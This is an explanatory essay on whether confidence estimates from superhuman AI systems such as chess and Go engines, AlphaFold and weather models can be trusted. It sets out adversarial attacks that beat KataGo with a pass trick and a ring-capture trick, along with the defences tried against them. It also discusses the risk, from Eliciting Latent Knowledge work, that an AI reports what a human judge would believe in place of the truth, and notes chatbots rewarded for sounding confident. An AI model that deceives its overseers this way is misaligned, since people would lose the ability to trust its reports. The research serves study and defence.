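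On a square board, the first player can win by taking the square diagonally next to the poisoned corner, which leaves two equal arms, and then copying the opponent's moves on the other arm. Boards two squares wide also have a simple winning method, but nobody has found one that works for rectangles in general. Making the board one square longer shouldn't matter much to a player who understands the game in general, but the program may instead have learned something equivalent to the copying method, which is useless on the longer boards.

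The researchers also trained versions with the solver's answers as extra guidance. On the 10×11 Chomp board, this version matched the solver on every move of its 60 games but failed on 6 of 35 positions reached by random moves. Perfect play in the usual positions therefore did not guarantee correct play in unusual ones on the same board. These programs were trained for the experiment, so their error rates do not reliably indicate those of an engine like Leela. The study compared moves and did not test whether the programs' estimated chances were calibrated.

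Othello allows a more direct comparison between estimates and proofs. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) proved that the game ends in a draw under perfect play, using Edax, a strong Othello program. Othello has roughly 10²⁸ possible positions, far too many to solve one by one, so Takizawa used Edax's estimates to choose a set of positions with 36 empty squares that would be enough to prove the draw if the estimates were right. A supercomputer then solved those positions exactly.

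When a proven value differed from the estimate, the program recorded the proven value and worked out which further positions it needed to solve. The proof is therefore sound even though some of the estimates were wrong.

This procedure checks Edax's estimates against the truth, but it isn't a calibration test. Edax estimates the final difference in stones, not a probability. To save time, the search usually established only whether the true difference fell above, below or inside a narrow band around zero. Takizawa also chose positions for their usefulness to the proof, so they are not a fair sample of Othello games. Researchers could still use the raw data he published to measure how often Edax picked the right winner at each estimated margin.

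### Contradictions without an answer key

Most chess positions aren't in any tablebase, but engines' game results can reveal errors there too. Haque, Husna and colleagues point out that if both sides played perfectly, every game from the same starting position would end the same way. If an engine plays itself several times from the same position and White wins some games while Black wins others, the engine must have made mistakes, even if nobody can identify them.

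Fluri and colleagues turned this kind of reasoning into a test of individual evaluations. They looked for pairs of positions that must have the same true value, whatever it is, and checked whether Leela rated them equally. They used four kinds of pair:

- If a player has only one legal move, the position has the same value before and after it.
- If the board has no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating or reflecting it changes nothing.
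- If White and Black swap positions and the other side is to move, the player to move has the same prospects.
- If Leela recommends a move as the best, playing it should leave the evaluation nearly unchanged.

The researchers generated 200,000 artificial positions for the rotations. The other checks used 400,000 positions from a database of real games. Leela searched 400 steps for each evaluation, enough for superhuman play. The table shows how often its expected scores for the same player differed by more than a given number of percentage points.

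| Check | Over 2.5 points | Over 12.5 points | Over 25 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Only legal move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapped sides | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare, but some were extreme. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, Leela's estimate fell to 0%, because White could now force checkmate.

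The rates are not directly comparable. The researchers compared each pawnless board with seven rotated or reflected versions and recorded the largest difference, which gave Leela more chances to fail. These artificial positions were also unlike most positions in real games. The low rate for swapped sides is probably partly due to Leela's design, since the board is encoded from the perspective of the player to move and the network therefore receives almost the same input both times.

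Contradictory evaluations prove an error even when nobody knows the position's true value. If Leela gives expected scores of 80% and 20% to two versions of the same position, the two errors must add up to at least 60 points. At least one evaluation is therefore off by 30 points or more, but the contradiction alone doesn't show which one.

It also puts a minimum on the Brier-style squared error. For two estimates *p* and *q* of the same true value *y*,

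average squared error = (average of *p* and *q* − *y*)² + ((*p* − *q*)/2)²

The second term doesn't contain *y*, so a tester can calculate it without knowing the correct answer. For evaluations of 80% and 20%, it is 0.3² = 0.09. Averaging the two evaluations would remove exactly that much error, whatever the correct answer is.

A contradiction doesn't prove bad calibration, however. If Ann gives a 34% chance of rain one morning and Ben gives 90%, their forecasts conflict, yet both forecasters are perfectly calibrated over the hundred days. An engine that switched between Ann's method and Ben's depending on the board's orientation would also be calibrated, but in one orientation it would fail to use information that it uses in the other.

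When Fluri and colleagues gave Leela eight times as many search steps, the number of contradictions fell by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A program that repeatedly altered pawnless positions to increase the disagreement found up to nine times as many contradictions as random sampling did. A low rate of contradictions on ordinary positions is therefore little protection against someone who deliberately searches for them.

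The method also works outside games. A forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning a football World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. Fluri and colleagues found that GPT-4, a leading language model in 2023, broke rules of this kind. For example, it predicted sporting records that got worse in later years, which is impossible. GPT-3.5, an earlier model, sometimes became more likely to grant a suspect bail after the researchers added crimes to the suspect's history.

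Passing a consistency test is much weaker evidence about an engine's accuracy than failing one. An engine that rated every position as exactly even would never contradict itself, but it would be useless. Evaluations of two mirrored boards can agree even when both are wrong in the same way, as can protein predictors trained on the same structures.

Developers could make an engine pass the test by averaging its evaluations over all eight orientations of a pawnless board, so that every orientation received the same evaluation. The second term in the formula would drop to zero, and the evaluations would improve by that amount. The first term, the distance between the average and the truth, would remain, and comparing orientations could not reveal it.

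## Go engines that were confident and wrong

A consistency check that compares a Go engine's evaluations across orientations of the board will miss an error that is the same in every orientation, but an opponent can still expose the error by winning. Lee Sedol did this to AlphaGo once, in their 2016 match. A program that researchers trained to find KataGo's errors has done it to KataGo thousands of times.

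In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it.

### Where the win estimate comes from

Game programs have long combined a search function with an evaluation function. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) traces this design to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. In modern Go engines, a neural network evaluates positions. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes the two main outputs of the network in KataGo, one such engine. The policy output gives each possible next move a probability, and the value output estimates the chance of winning.

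KataGo trains its policy and value outputs by playing against itself. Training moves the policy output towards the moves that the search ranked highest, and the value output towards the result of the game. A value estimate of 70% for one side is therefore a forecast that this side would win about 70% of games from similar positions if KataGo played both sides.

During a game, the search adds one position at a time to a tree of possible continuations. At each branch, it follows the move with the highest score:

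score = *V* + *cP*√*N* / (1 + *n*)

*V* is the average value estimate of the positions examined after that move, and *n* is the number of those positions. *P* is the move's policy probability, *N* is the total of *n* over all the moves, and *c* is a constant. Here is an invented example after 100 steps, with *c* set to 1.

| Move | *V* | *P* | *n* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.50 | 80 | 0.66 |
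| B | 0.55 | 0.30 | 19 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.58 | 0.002 | 1 | 0.59 |

The search explores B next, because B looks only slightly worse than A and has been explored less. C looks better than B, but the search will neglect it for a long time because its policy probability is so low. The search can miss a strong but unusual reply this way.

The engine usually plays the move it has examined most. Its win estimate, like Leela's, is an average of the evaluations in the search tree, so search can correct a wrong evaluation only if it reaches later positions that the network evaluates correctly.

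### AlphaGo's 70%

Lee lost the first three games of the match. In the fourth, on 13 March 2016, he surprised the commentators with move 78, and AlphaGo replied with a mistake. WGBH's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016) quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who wrote on Twitter that the value network's estimate of AlphaGo's chance of winning was about 70% at move 79, the mistaken reply, and "then dived on move 87", eight moves later. AlphaGo never recovered and resigned.

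The professional player Michael Redmond reviewed the game and concluded that Lee's move 78 didn't work (Garlock, 2016, *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*). If he was right, a high estimate of AlphaGo's chances was still reasonable after Lee's move and became wrong only when AlphaGo replied. AlphaGo's search may have neglected Lee's move because it was so unusual, but DeepMind's team was still trying to understand the mistake the next day.

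The engine's estimate stayed high for several moves after the mistake, which is a clearer sign of an error than the loss. The loss alone is not evidence of bad calibration, because a calibrated engine should lose 30% of the games in which it estimates a 70% chance of winning.

AlphaGo's confidence in other games turned out to be justified, even when it puzzled experts. According to the American Go E-Journal, Hassabis said that AlphaGo was confident of winning game 2 from the midway point, while the professional commentators couldn't tell who was ahead. In game 5, which AlphaGo also won, it let a group of its own stones die around move 58, which looked like another blunder. The professional player Fan Hui studied the program's data and found that its estimated chance of winning had barely changed. In *Challenge Match*, Fan says the estimate rose from 56% at move 26 to 76% at move 80 and 92%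 at move 144.

Lee said after game 4 that AlphaGo had more difficulty playing Black and responded badly to unexpected moves, DW reported. He then chose to play Black in game 5, which gave AlphaGo the colour he thought it played better, and he lost. His win in game 4 showed that AlphaGo could be badly wrong, but it didn't give him a reliable way to make that happen again.

AlphaGo's 37th move in game 2 of the match astonished professionals, and DeepMind said the program had given it a probability of one in 10,000. That was AlphaGo's estimate of the chance that a human would play the move, though people sometimes confuse it with the program's estimate of its chance of winning. AlphaGo can still play a move with such a low probability if its search finds that the move leads to good positions.

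### A program trained to beat KataGo

To find KataGo's errors systematically, Wang and colleagues trained an attacking program, which they call an adversary, against fixed copies of KataGo. They started with early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as the adversary began to win. The adversary learned only from its own moves. When it searched, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position, but the attack didn't use the network's internal settings.

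A game of Go ends when both players pass in turn, and the first attacker exploited this. It secured one corner and left stray stones across the rest of the board. KataGo, playing without search, passed before capturing those stones. Under the scoring rules, it got no points for the territory around them and lost.

KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 games, a win rate of 1.2%. After its last move in every game, its value output, which estimates its chance of winning, was above 99.5%. On average, it predicted a win by 134.5 points when it was one move away from losing by 86.

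Human players would normally agree to remove the stray stones, but the researchers had set KataGo to play by rules that leave them on the board. Those rules were also among the most common in its training, so a difference in rules doesn't explain its mistake. The positions weren't inherently hard to judge, since the attacker's own network predicted that the attacker would win 98.6% of the games, and it won 98.8%. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo was so wrong because the games were very different from those it had played against itself.

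This attack stopped working when KataGo searched as few as 32 steps per move. The researchers also blocked it by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result. They then trained a second attacker against the patched version.

### Over 99% until just before the capture

The second attacker starts by placing a small group of stones that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds the group with a ring of its own stones. The attacker then gradually surrounds the ring from outside and captures it, which usually decides the game. The table shows the attacker's results against KataGo without the patch.

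| KataGo's search steps per move | Games | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman with a little over 128 search steps per move. Ten million steps take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

The attacker plays Go badly. It lost to one of the researchers, an amateur, and reached only a beginner's rank in more than 2,300 games on a public server. Training it took 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

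In one game the researchers analysed, KataGo's win estimate passed 90% before move 10. The attacker began surrounding KataGo's ring of stones at move 74 and took more than 100 moves to finish. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with simple moves that a player with a few months' experience might find.

KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and collapsed near the end, often just one move before the capture. By then, KataGo usually could no longer save the game. In a sample of 25 games that the attacker won, its last chance to do so came about six moves before the capture on average. In 25 games with 10 million search steps, it came about eight moves before.

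Such collapses should be rare if the estimates are calibrated. A calibrated engine loses 1% of the games in which its estimated chance of winning reaches 99%. It loses half of those in which the estimate later falls to 50%, so at most 2% of the games that reach 99% can include such a fall. With 4,096 search steps, KataGo lost 97% of its games against the attacker.

While the ring can still be saved, an estimate of 99% may be right about what would happen if a strong player took over from KataGo. It is wrong about the actual game, because KataGo won't make the saving move. Once the ring can't be saved, the estimate is also wrong about perfect play.

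David Wu, KataGo's creator, suspects that the network miscounts when stones form a ring. Information passing around the ring returns to its starting point, and the network may count the same empty neighbouring points again, which would make the group look much safer than it is. Wang and colleagues tested positions in which changing one or two stones broke the ring without affecting which groups would survive or which moves were best. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the intact and broken versions very differently. A consistency check could have exposed the error, but only if the tester had thought to compare the two.

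Self-play may not correct this sort of error. If both copies of KataGo rate an endangered ring as safe, neither will play to capture it, and the games will seem to confirm that rings are safe.

People can use the method without a computer. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it by studying the attacker's games. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo program then available on a public server, and also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. The researcher beat both KataGo and another engine, Leela Zero, when each searched 100,000 steps per move. He understood the method well enough to adapt it to Leela Zero, whereas the original attacker, which had trained only against KataGo, won just 6% of its games against that engine.

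### Defences that stopped the last attack

More search corrects some of KataGo's mistakes, but not all of them. Wang and colleagues examined ten decisive positions in which KataGo had chosen a losing move after 1,600 search steps. With 500,000 steps, it found a winning move in eight of them. In five other positions, taken from games in which KataGo had searched a million steps per move, it still chose a losing move after a billion steps.

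From December 2022, Wu started about one in 1,250 of KataGo's training games from positions with rings. By May 2023, the original attacker no longer won when KataGo used a moderate amount of search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of its games against the new version with 4,096 steps of search.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others. One was a nine-round arms race in which they alternately trained a defender against the latest attacker and an attacker against the latest defender. The other replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. The table shows how often newly trained attackers won.

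| Defended engine | Attacker's wins, 4,096 steps | Attacker's wins, 65,536 steps | Attacker's training compute, relative to the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | – | 78% | 467% |

The last figure is high because the vision transformer received far less training than KataGo. It was also a weaker player, though Tseng and colleagues estimate that it reached top human level with 32,768 steps.

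All the attackers in the table won by capturing rings, but the rings had different shapes and surroundings. To a person, these differences are minor, and the defence is always to capture the small group inside the ring in time. A separate attack on the December 2023 version used no ring. It led KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, then took advantage of a rule against repeating positions. It won 91% of its games when KataGo searched 512 steps, but did worse when KataGo searched more.

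The defences worked against the attacks they were built for. After Wu added examples of two attacks to KataGo's training in early 2024, the attacks' win rates fell from 65% to 3% and from 91% to zero. Tseng and colleagues then trained the attacker that beat the May 2024 version. In their nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them. But a defender has to withstand every attack, because an attacker needs only one that works.

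The nine-round defence offered some protection against an attacker from outside the arms race, which won 81% of its games at 512 steps but only 4% at 4,096. The defence also weakened KataGo's ordinary play, and the original version won 66% of its games against the defended one.

No one appears to have published a new test of these defences in 2025 or 2026. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) repeats the original result of more than 97% and describes a faster search for a program's weaknesses that doesn't require training an attacker. Tseng and colleagues did not test the larger KataGo networks that appeared from May 2024, so it is unclear how well current versions would resist a new attacker.

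### "This almost never happens in normal play"

This weakness may not matter to someone who uses KataGo to review ordinary games. Wang and colleagues agree that rings are very uncommon in normal play. KataGo had been public since 2019 and many professionals used it, but the researchers knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before them.

For that user, the reply is mostly right. Suppose KataGo misjudges a ring and loses in one of every 10,000 ordinary games that it rates at 99%. Its true win rate is then about 98.99%, and no calibration check of realistic size would detect the difference. KataGo should also pass such a check, because its estimates are accurate for those games.

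The reply fails when the opponent can influence which positions arise. Suppose that when KataGo estimates a 99% chance of winning, it wins 99% of games against ordinary opponents but only 3% against opponents who use the ring attack.

| Share of opponents using the attack | Share of "99%" games that KataGo wins |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| 1% | 98% |
| 10% | 89% |
| 50% | 51% |
| All | 3% |

KataGo's estimates are the same in every row, and only the opponents change. Recalibration wouldn't solve the problem. If one in ten opponents used the attack, lowering "99%" to 89% would make the average right, but the new figure would be too low against ordinary opponents and far too high against attackers.

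In ordinary play, an engine's errors occur as often as the positions that cause them, so its average error over past games is a good guide to future ones. But an opponent who searches for errors can produce the same rare position in every game. Good average calibration doesn't prevent this, because an engine can be off by 99 percentage points in one position out of 10,000 and still have an average error of about 0.01 points. Designers who adjust a protein until AlphaFold gives it a high confidence score run a similar risk, even though they aren't trying to fool the program.

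Positions that are rare in normal play can also be easy to bring about. Wang and colleagues examined ten games that the attacker lost. In all ten, KataGo still formed a ring or came within one stone of forming one. In four of them, the attacker missed a chance to capture the ring.

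## What the cases share and whether it extends to questions nobody can check

KataGo's confidence estimates were almost completely unreliable against one kind of attack, while AlphaFold's stayed reliable on thousands of proteins whose structures nobody had solved when DeepMind trained it. Comparing the cases helps narrow down the reasons for the difference.

| Case | What the figure means | Training | Source of truth | Familiar cases | Unfamiliar cases |
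|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single proteins: AlphaFold's pLDDT | Expected accuracy around each residue | True lDDT scores on solved structures | Structures solved later | Calibrated on average | Appropriately low for orphan proteins, suspiciously high for some disordered regions |
| Complexes: AlphaFold's ipTM | Expected similarity to the true arrangement | Position errors on solved structures | Structures solved later | Good ranking, but too high as a probability | Ranking mostly survives, corrections often don't transfer |
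| Weather: AI ensembles | A range of possible weather | Decades of past weather | Later weather, mostly through reanalysis | Spread close to errors, though 90% ranges are often too narrow | Good probabilities of record heat, mixed results further beyond the records |
| Hurricanes: DeepMind's ensemble | A range of tracks and wind speeds | Past weather and nearly 5,000 storms | Official storm records | Good track probabilities for 2023 and 2024, winds slightly overconfident | No published test |
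| Chess: Stockfish and Leela | Chances of a win, draw or loss | Results of engine games | Game results and tablebases | Close match when Stockfish plays itself | Badly overconfident for human players, rare large errors in Leela |
| Go: KataGo | Chance of winning | Results of games against itself | Game results | Little sign of error in normal play, but no direct check | Above 99% for most of the games it lost to the ring attack |

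### Five possible explanations

Developers trained every system in the table on real outcomes or fitted its confidence to them afterwards, so the use of real outcomes can't by itself explain why some systems gave reliable confidence estimates and others didn't. KataGo learned its win estimates from the results of finished games, and AlphaFold learned pLDDT from solved structures. The training objective does matter. GraphCast also learned from real weather, but under a score that favours a single best guess, and the ensemble its developers built from it was overconfident. Nobody trained ipTM to predict whether a complex would pass a DockQ threshold, and it is a poor guide to that probability until it is recalibrated.

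The source of the outcomes also matters. AlphaFold doesn't affect how proteins fold, but the results of the games KataGo trained on depended on its own play.

Similarity to past cases explains more of the table. Rings were very rare in KataGo's training games, and a correction fitted to one collection of protein complexes made the scores worse on another. But systems can also do well on unfamiliar cases. Jumper and colleagues found that AlphaFold's high accuracy extends to proteins with new folds, and Wessel and colleagues found that probabilities were sound for temperatures above any in a place's historical record.

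Nobody has a reliable way to measure similarity in advance. The two studies of small molecules, for example, measured novelty differently and reached different conclusions about whether it matters. In Go, a ring of stones looks to a person much like any other large group. Calling a case unfamiliar only after the system has failed on it doesn't explain the failure.

A confidence figure can be tested when it refers to a precisely defined event. ipTM estimates a degree of similarity, and Elofsson and colleagues had to choose what would count as success before they could turn it into a probability. Even a chance of winning at chess needs a definition. In *Stockfish has included WDL stats in engine output*, a discussion on the TalkChess forum, one contributor argues that measuring each position's chances directly would take an unreasonable amount of computing and require some artificial source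 of variety in the games, which might change the results. The contributor prefers to take a fixed collection of positions and count how often those with similar features, such as the same evaluation and stage of the game, led to a win. The answer then depends on the collection. A clear definition doesn't guarantee an accurate figure, even for an event as clear as KataGo winning a particular game.

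Continuing feedback keeps confidence estimates accurate when conditions change. Stockfish's developers refitted its win curve in January 2026 using 3.1 million games. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260115-2119* (2026) records that the internal score used to set +1.00 moved from 377 to 385. By September it had dropped to 304. Nobody could have told from the evaluations alone that the second change would be ten times as large as the first. Feedback can also correct both overconfidence and underconfidence. Asch and colleagues found that NeuralGCM's rainfall ranges were sometimes too wide at confidence levels below 90%, and their method corrected those as well as the ranges that were too narrow.

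Feedback isn't always necessary, though. AlphaFold's confidence score, pLDDT, remained calibrated without any adjustment on structures released up to nearly three years after the training cut-off. Feedback also isn't always enough, since KataGo's extra training against each attack worked only until researchers trained a new attacker.

The last feature the cases may share is that nobody selected the predictions for high confidence. Selection is harmless in its simplest form. If 90% of a system's "90%" claims are true, that is still so after a user discards all the other claims. Elofsson and colleagues checked this by keeping only the models with the highest ipTM, and the recalibrated probabilities still closely matched the share of those models that passed.

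Confidence scores can become unreliable when a search for high scores creates new cases. In a made-up example, 100 ordinary protein designs score above 90, and 95 of them work. A program that keeps altering designs to raise their scores might find ten times as many good high-scoring designs but a thousand times as many bad ones. With 950 good designs and 5,000 bad ones, only 16% of those scoring above 90 would work. KataGo's attacker did something similar when it learned to produce positions that KataGo misjudged.

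The table fits a rule that combines several of these explanations. Confidence figures were accurate when developers had fitted them to the event users cared about and new cases arose in much the same way as the old ones. A new opponent, an unfamiliar kind of protein and a search for high scores all violate the second condition, and feedback helps people notice when this happens.

Six cases are too few to separate five overlapping explanations, so experiments that changed one thing at a time are better evidence. Changing only KataGo's opponent made its win estimates useless, and the correction for ipTM became unreliable when it was applied unchanged to new complexes.

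### When the numbers fail but the ranking survives

A system whose probabilities are wrong may still rank its predictions usefully, as ipTM did for new complexes and unfamiliar small molecules. In other conditions, the ranking is unreliable too. KataGo estimates a 99% chance of winning at some point in nearly every game against an attacker, so that figure can't distinguish the games it will win from those it will lose. AlphaFold 3 ranks different antibody complexes well but is much worse at choosing among its own models of the same complex. For proteins that switch between two folds, selecting the highest-confidence models made the results worse.

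If a system's confidence scores still rank candidates well, a laboratory that can test only ten of a hundred can use the ranking to choose which ten. It can't use the ranking alone to predict whether nine of them will succeed or one. Turning the ranking into probabilities requires known outcomes for a few dozen cases, and those outcomes aren't available for questions nobody can check.

### A growing lead or unfamiliar cases

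Weather forecasting offers little evidence that confidence estimates become less reliable as a system moves further ahead of human experts. Later AI ensembles have been more accurate than earlier ones without becoming steadily worse calibrated. For example, DeepMind's hurricane ensemble was more accurate than ENS on storm tracks and about as well calibrated.

Wessel and colleagues tested heat forecasts for increasingly rare events. They used the Brier score to measure how well each model predicted, three days ahead, whether the temperature would pass a given threshold. WeatherNext 2 beat ENS by 23% for the hottest tenth of past conditions and by 24% for all-time records, while GenCast's lead over ENS grew from 16% to 21%. Across these thresholds, the number of events implied by each AI model's probabilities stayed within a few percent of the number that occurred. The comparison is with a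 physics-based model instead of human experts, but it shows that a system can keep or extend its lead on rare events without losing its calibration.

The most telling case is Go, where KataGo is far stronger than any human on average but lost rings of stones that a player with a few months' experience might have saved. Its confidence estimates were wrong in positions where it no longer had a lead. "Superhuman" describes an average over many positions, so a superhuman system can still be worse than a beginner in some of them.

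This evidence suggests that the problem is unfamiliar cases, although no experiment has varied a system's lead over humans while keeping the cases equally familiar. A growing lead does cause harm indirectly, because fewer people can recognise a mistake before the outcome reveals it.

### The argument for trusting confidence on uncheckable questions

The true value of a chess position with 30 pieces may remain unknown forever. There is still a right answer, so a system's confidence can be good or bad even if nobody can ever tell.

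The case for trusting it anyway can be set out in four steps:

1. On cases like those they were trained or tuned on, several superhuman systems have given confidence figures that were well calibrated, or that became so after a simple correction.
2. The systems gave many of those figures before anyone knew the answers, so they were not copying an expert's verdict.
3. A system draws on the same knowledge when it answers a question that people will never be able to check.
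4. Its confidence on that question therefore deserves similar trust.

The table supports the first step, with exceptions. The second step holds for the predictions researchers tested, but not for the training, which needed known answers. Most of the dispute is about the third step, because a system that uses the same knowledge in two tasks may not report it equally faithfully in both.

A closely related hope appears in work on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems behave as people intend. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. People train it to answer questions about simple scenes in which they know what happened, and hope that it will also answer honestly about scenes too complicated for them to follow. They write that this seems plausible at first sight, because the system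 must already understand something about the scene to predict the camera's picture, and the most natural way to answer may be to put that understanding into words.

Christiano and colleagues then describe how it could fail. The system could predict what a person watching the video would believe and report that instead of what it has worked out itself. They call the honest version a "direct translator" and the other a "human simulator". If a thief replaces the diamond and tampers with the camera so skilfully that nobody could notice, the direct translator reports the theft and the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe.

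### Objections

Every confidence figure in the table was trained on, or fitted to, outcomes that didn't depend on human opinion. AlphaGo is a partial exception because Google DeepMind first trained it on thousands of games by human experts, but its value network learned to predict the winner, which the rules of Go determine. A question that nobody can check provides no such outcome. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be consistent with themselves, makes an exception for calibration because a model can't compute the target for its confidence on its own, so the training needs an external source of truth.

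Where there are no outcomes to check against, people could judge the answers instead. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that this fails if the judge makes mistakes that a system can learn to predict. Suppose a judge marks 1,000 answers and is predictably wrong on 50 of them. A system that always gives the true answer gets 950 marks, while one that predicts the judge's opinion gets all 1,000, so training favours the second. The second system's confidence could also be perfectly calibrated to the judge's opinion rather than the truth, so that "95%" would mean a 95% chance that the judge agrees.

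A second objection applies even if the judge never makes a mistake in training. Researchers have tested confidence only on questions whose answers eventually became available, and two systems that behave identically on all of those can differ on the rest. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an AI that learns from an engineer's labels to tell whether code is correct. If all the labels are right, training can't distinguish an AI that predicts whether the code is correct from one that predicts what the engineer would say. Their answers differ only when the code has a flaw too subtle for the engineer to find.

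Their main theorem generalises the example. Suppose the judge is always right in training but would be wrong in some other situation, and that the training method doesn't favour any one system over others that perform equally well. The method may then produce a system that imitates the judge rather than one that answers honestly. Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the one to which the system assigns the highest probability, so the theorem covers single answers, not probabilities. But a system that reports the judge's likely answer could just as easily report the judge's likely confidence.

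The theorem shows that honesty isn't guaranteed, but it doesn't establish how likely dishonesty is. Christiano and colleagues also say only that it isn't obvious which of their two versions training would find.

KataGo shows how this can happen without any human judge. In its training games, the chance of winning was the same as the chance of winning against KataGo. Its estimate of over 99% in a ring position may even have been accurate for a game against a copy of itself, since the copy might never have captured the ring. An opponent from outside the training games exposed the difference between the two chances. When nobody can check the answer to a question, there is no comparable way to expose such a difference.

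The third objection is that all these systems are narrow predictors, while most people who ask an AI a question nobody can check are using a chatbot. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a chatbot's stated confidence is just generated text. It reflects how people express confidence, and ordinary training on text doesn't tie it to how often the model is right.

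Developers also train chatbots partly on people's approval, which is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose raters can't tell which answers are correct, and approve of 80% of confident answers and 60% of hedged ones. A model then gets the most approval by always sounding confident, so its confidence doesn't show which answers are likely to be correct. *Position* cites studies in which the calibration of language models got worse after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its answers.

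### Replies

The best reply to the first objection is that confidence estimates can stay informative well beyond the training examples. When Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues tested pLDDT on newly solved proteins, AlphaFold could not have learned from expert opinion which parts of its predictions were doubtful. It had learned something about its own errors that carried over to new proteins.

This reply is weaker against the second objection, because laboratories eventually solved all the proteins in the test. The chemical measurements of distances inside human cells go a little further. They broadly supported AlphaFold's confident predictions for proteins that nobody had solved, although they could not detect small errors.

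Partial checks of this kind are often available when a complete answer isn't. Fluri and colleagues connect their consistency checks to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems when people can't easily judge the results. Their checks are used to find answers that are certainly incorrect, while other methods in that field are used to get answers that people can be confident are correct, often by having people and models work together. Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency checks could also help catch a dishonest model, on the assumption that it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth. That assumption looks doubtful for a human simulator, which could report a person's mistaken but consistent beliefs.

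Agreement between different systems, which Seçkin and colleagues used for orphan proteins, is another partial check, although similar systems can make the same mistakes. Christiano and colleagues discuss a version in which people watch the diamond with many independent cameras and sensors. They think this is sensible but worry that it will stop working once a system can carry out plans sophisticated enough to fool all the sensors at once. They would also prefer not to depend on an arms race between the sensors and the AI. Their concern applies most to a system that searches for plans that look good to people. AlphaFold doesn't choose how a protein folds, and a weather model doesn't influence the weather, so the partial checks are safer for them.

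Another approach is to train a system using its internal workings as well as its behaviour. The theorem of Friedl and colleagues leaves this open, because it covers only methods that depend on behaviour alone. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes one such idea, from a competition for solutions to the diamond problem. A human simulator has to contain a model of what people believe, so developers could train a second network to predict people's beliefs from the first system's internal activity, and penalise the first system if the predictions are too accurate. But an honest system's internal activity would also help predict people's beliefs, because people are often right.

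When checking claims is difficult but possible, the most practical approach is to check a random sample. Suppose a system makes 10,000 claims with 90% confidence and an institute can settle only 100. If it picks those 100 at random and 90 turn out to be true, the share of true claims among all 10,000 is probably between about 83% and 94%. This method requires no assumption about how the system reached its answers, but the sample must be random, because settling the 100 easiest claims would reveal little about the hard ones. If a whole class of questions can never be settled, no sample can include it, and trusting the system's confidence on those questions requires assuming that they are like the others.

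### Whether greater ability improves stated uncertainty

General-purpose models are a useful test of the chatbot objection, because anyone can ask them for a probability and compare it with the answer. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, including arithmetic, the exact wording of famous books, and facts a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model chose one of four options and stated how likely its answer was to be right.

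Larger models had better Brier scores than smaller ones of the same generation. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with 0.103 each, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer who had internet access and a minute per question. Newer models were not always better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's newest, came last with 0.367. GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at standard effort, but did not improve further at high effort.

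ffrench-Constant and colleagues present these scores as a measure of calibration, but the Brier score also rewards accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time and always says "90%" scores 0.09. One that is right 60% of the time and always says "60%" scores 0.24, although it is just as well calibrated. It would even do worse than a random guesser who says "25%", who scores 0.1875. Some of the larger models' advantage may therefore come simply from knowing more answers.

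Another study, *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026), suggests that the models tied at the top of ConfidenceBench express confidence differently. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 83.8% of the study's questions correctly, and its average stated confidence was also 83.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidence was mostly near the top of the scale. The study used different questions from ConfidenceBench, so it doesn't show which model was better calibrated on that benchmark.

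Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, come closer to separating calibration from ability. They gave 11 models a person's sex and an age the person had reached, and asked them to guess the age at death and state the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the real probability for each guess, and even the best possible guesses would succeed only 56.8% of the time.

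| Type of model | Average stated confidence | Actual chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models (5) | 53.5% | 54.2% |
| Chat models (6) | 66.5% | 52.8% |

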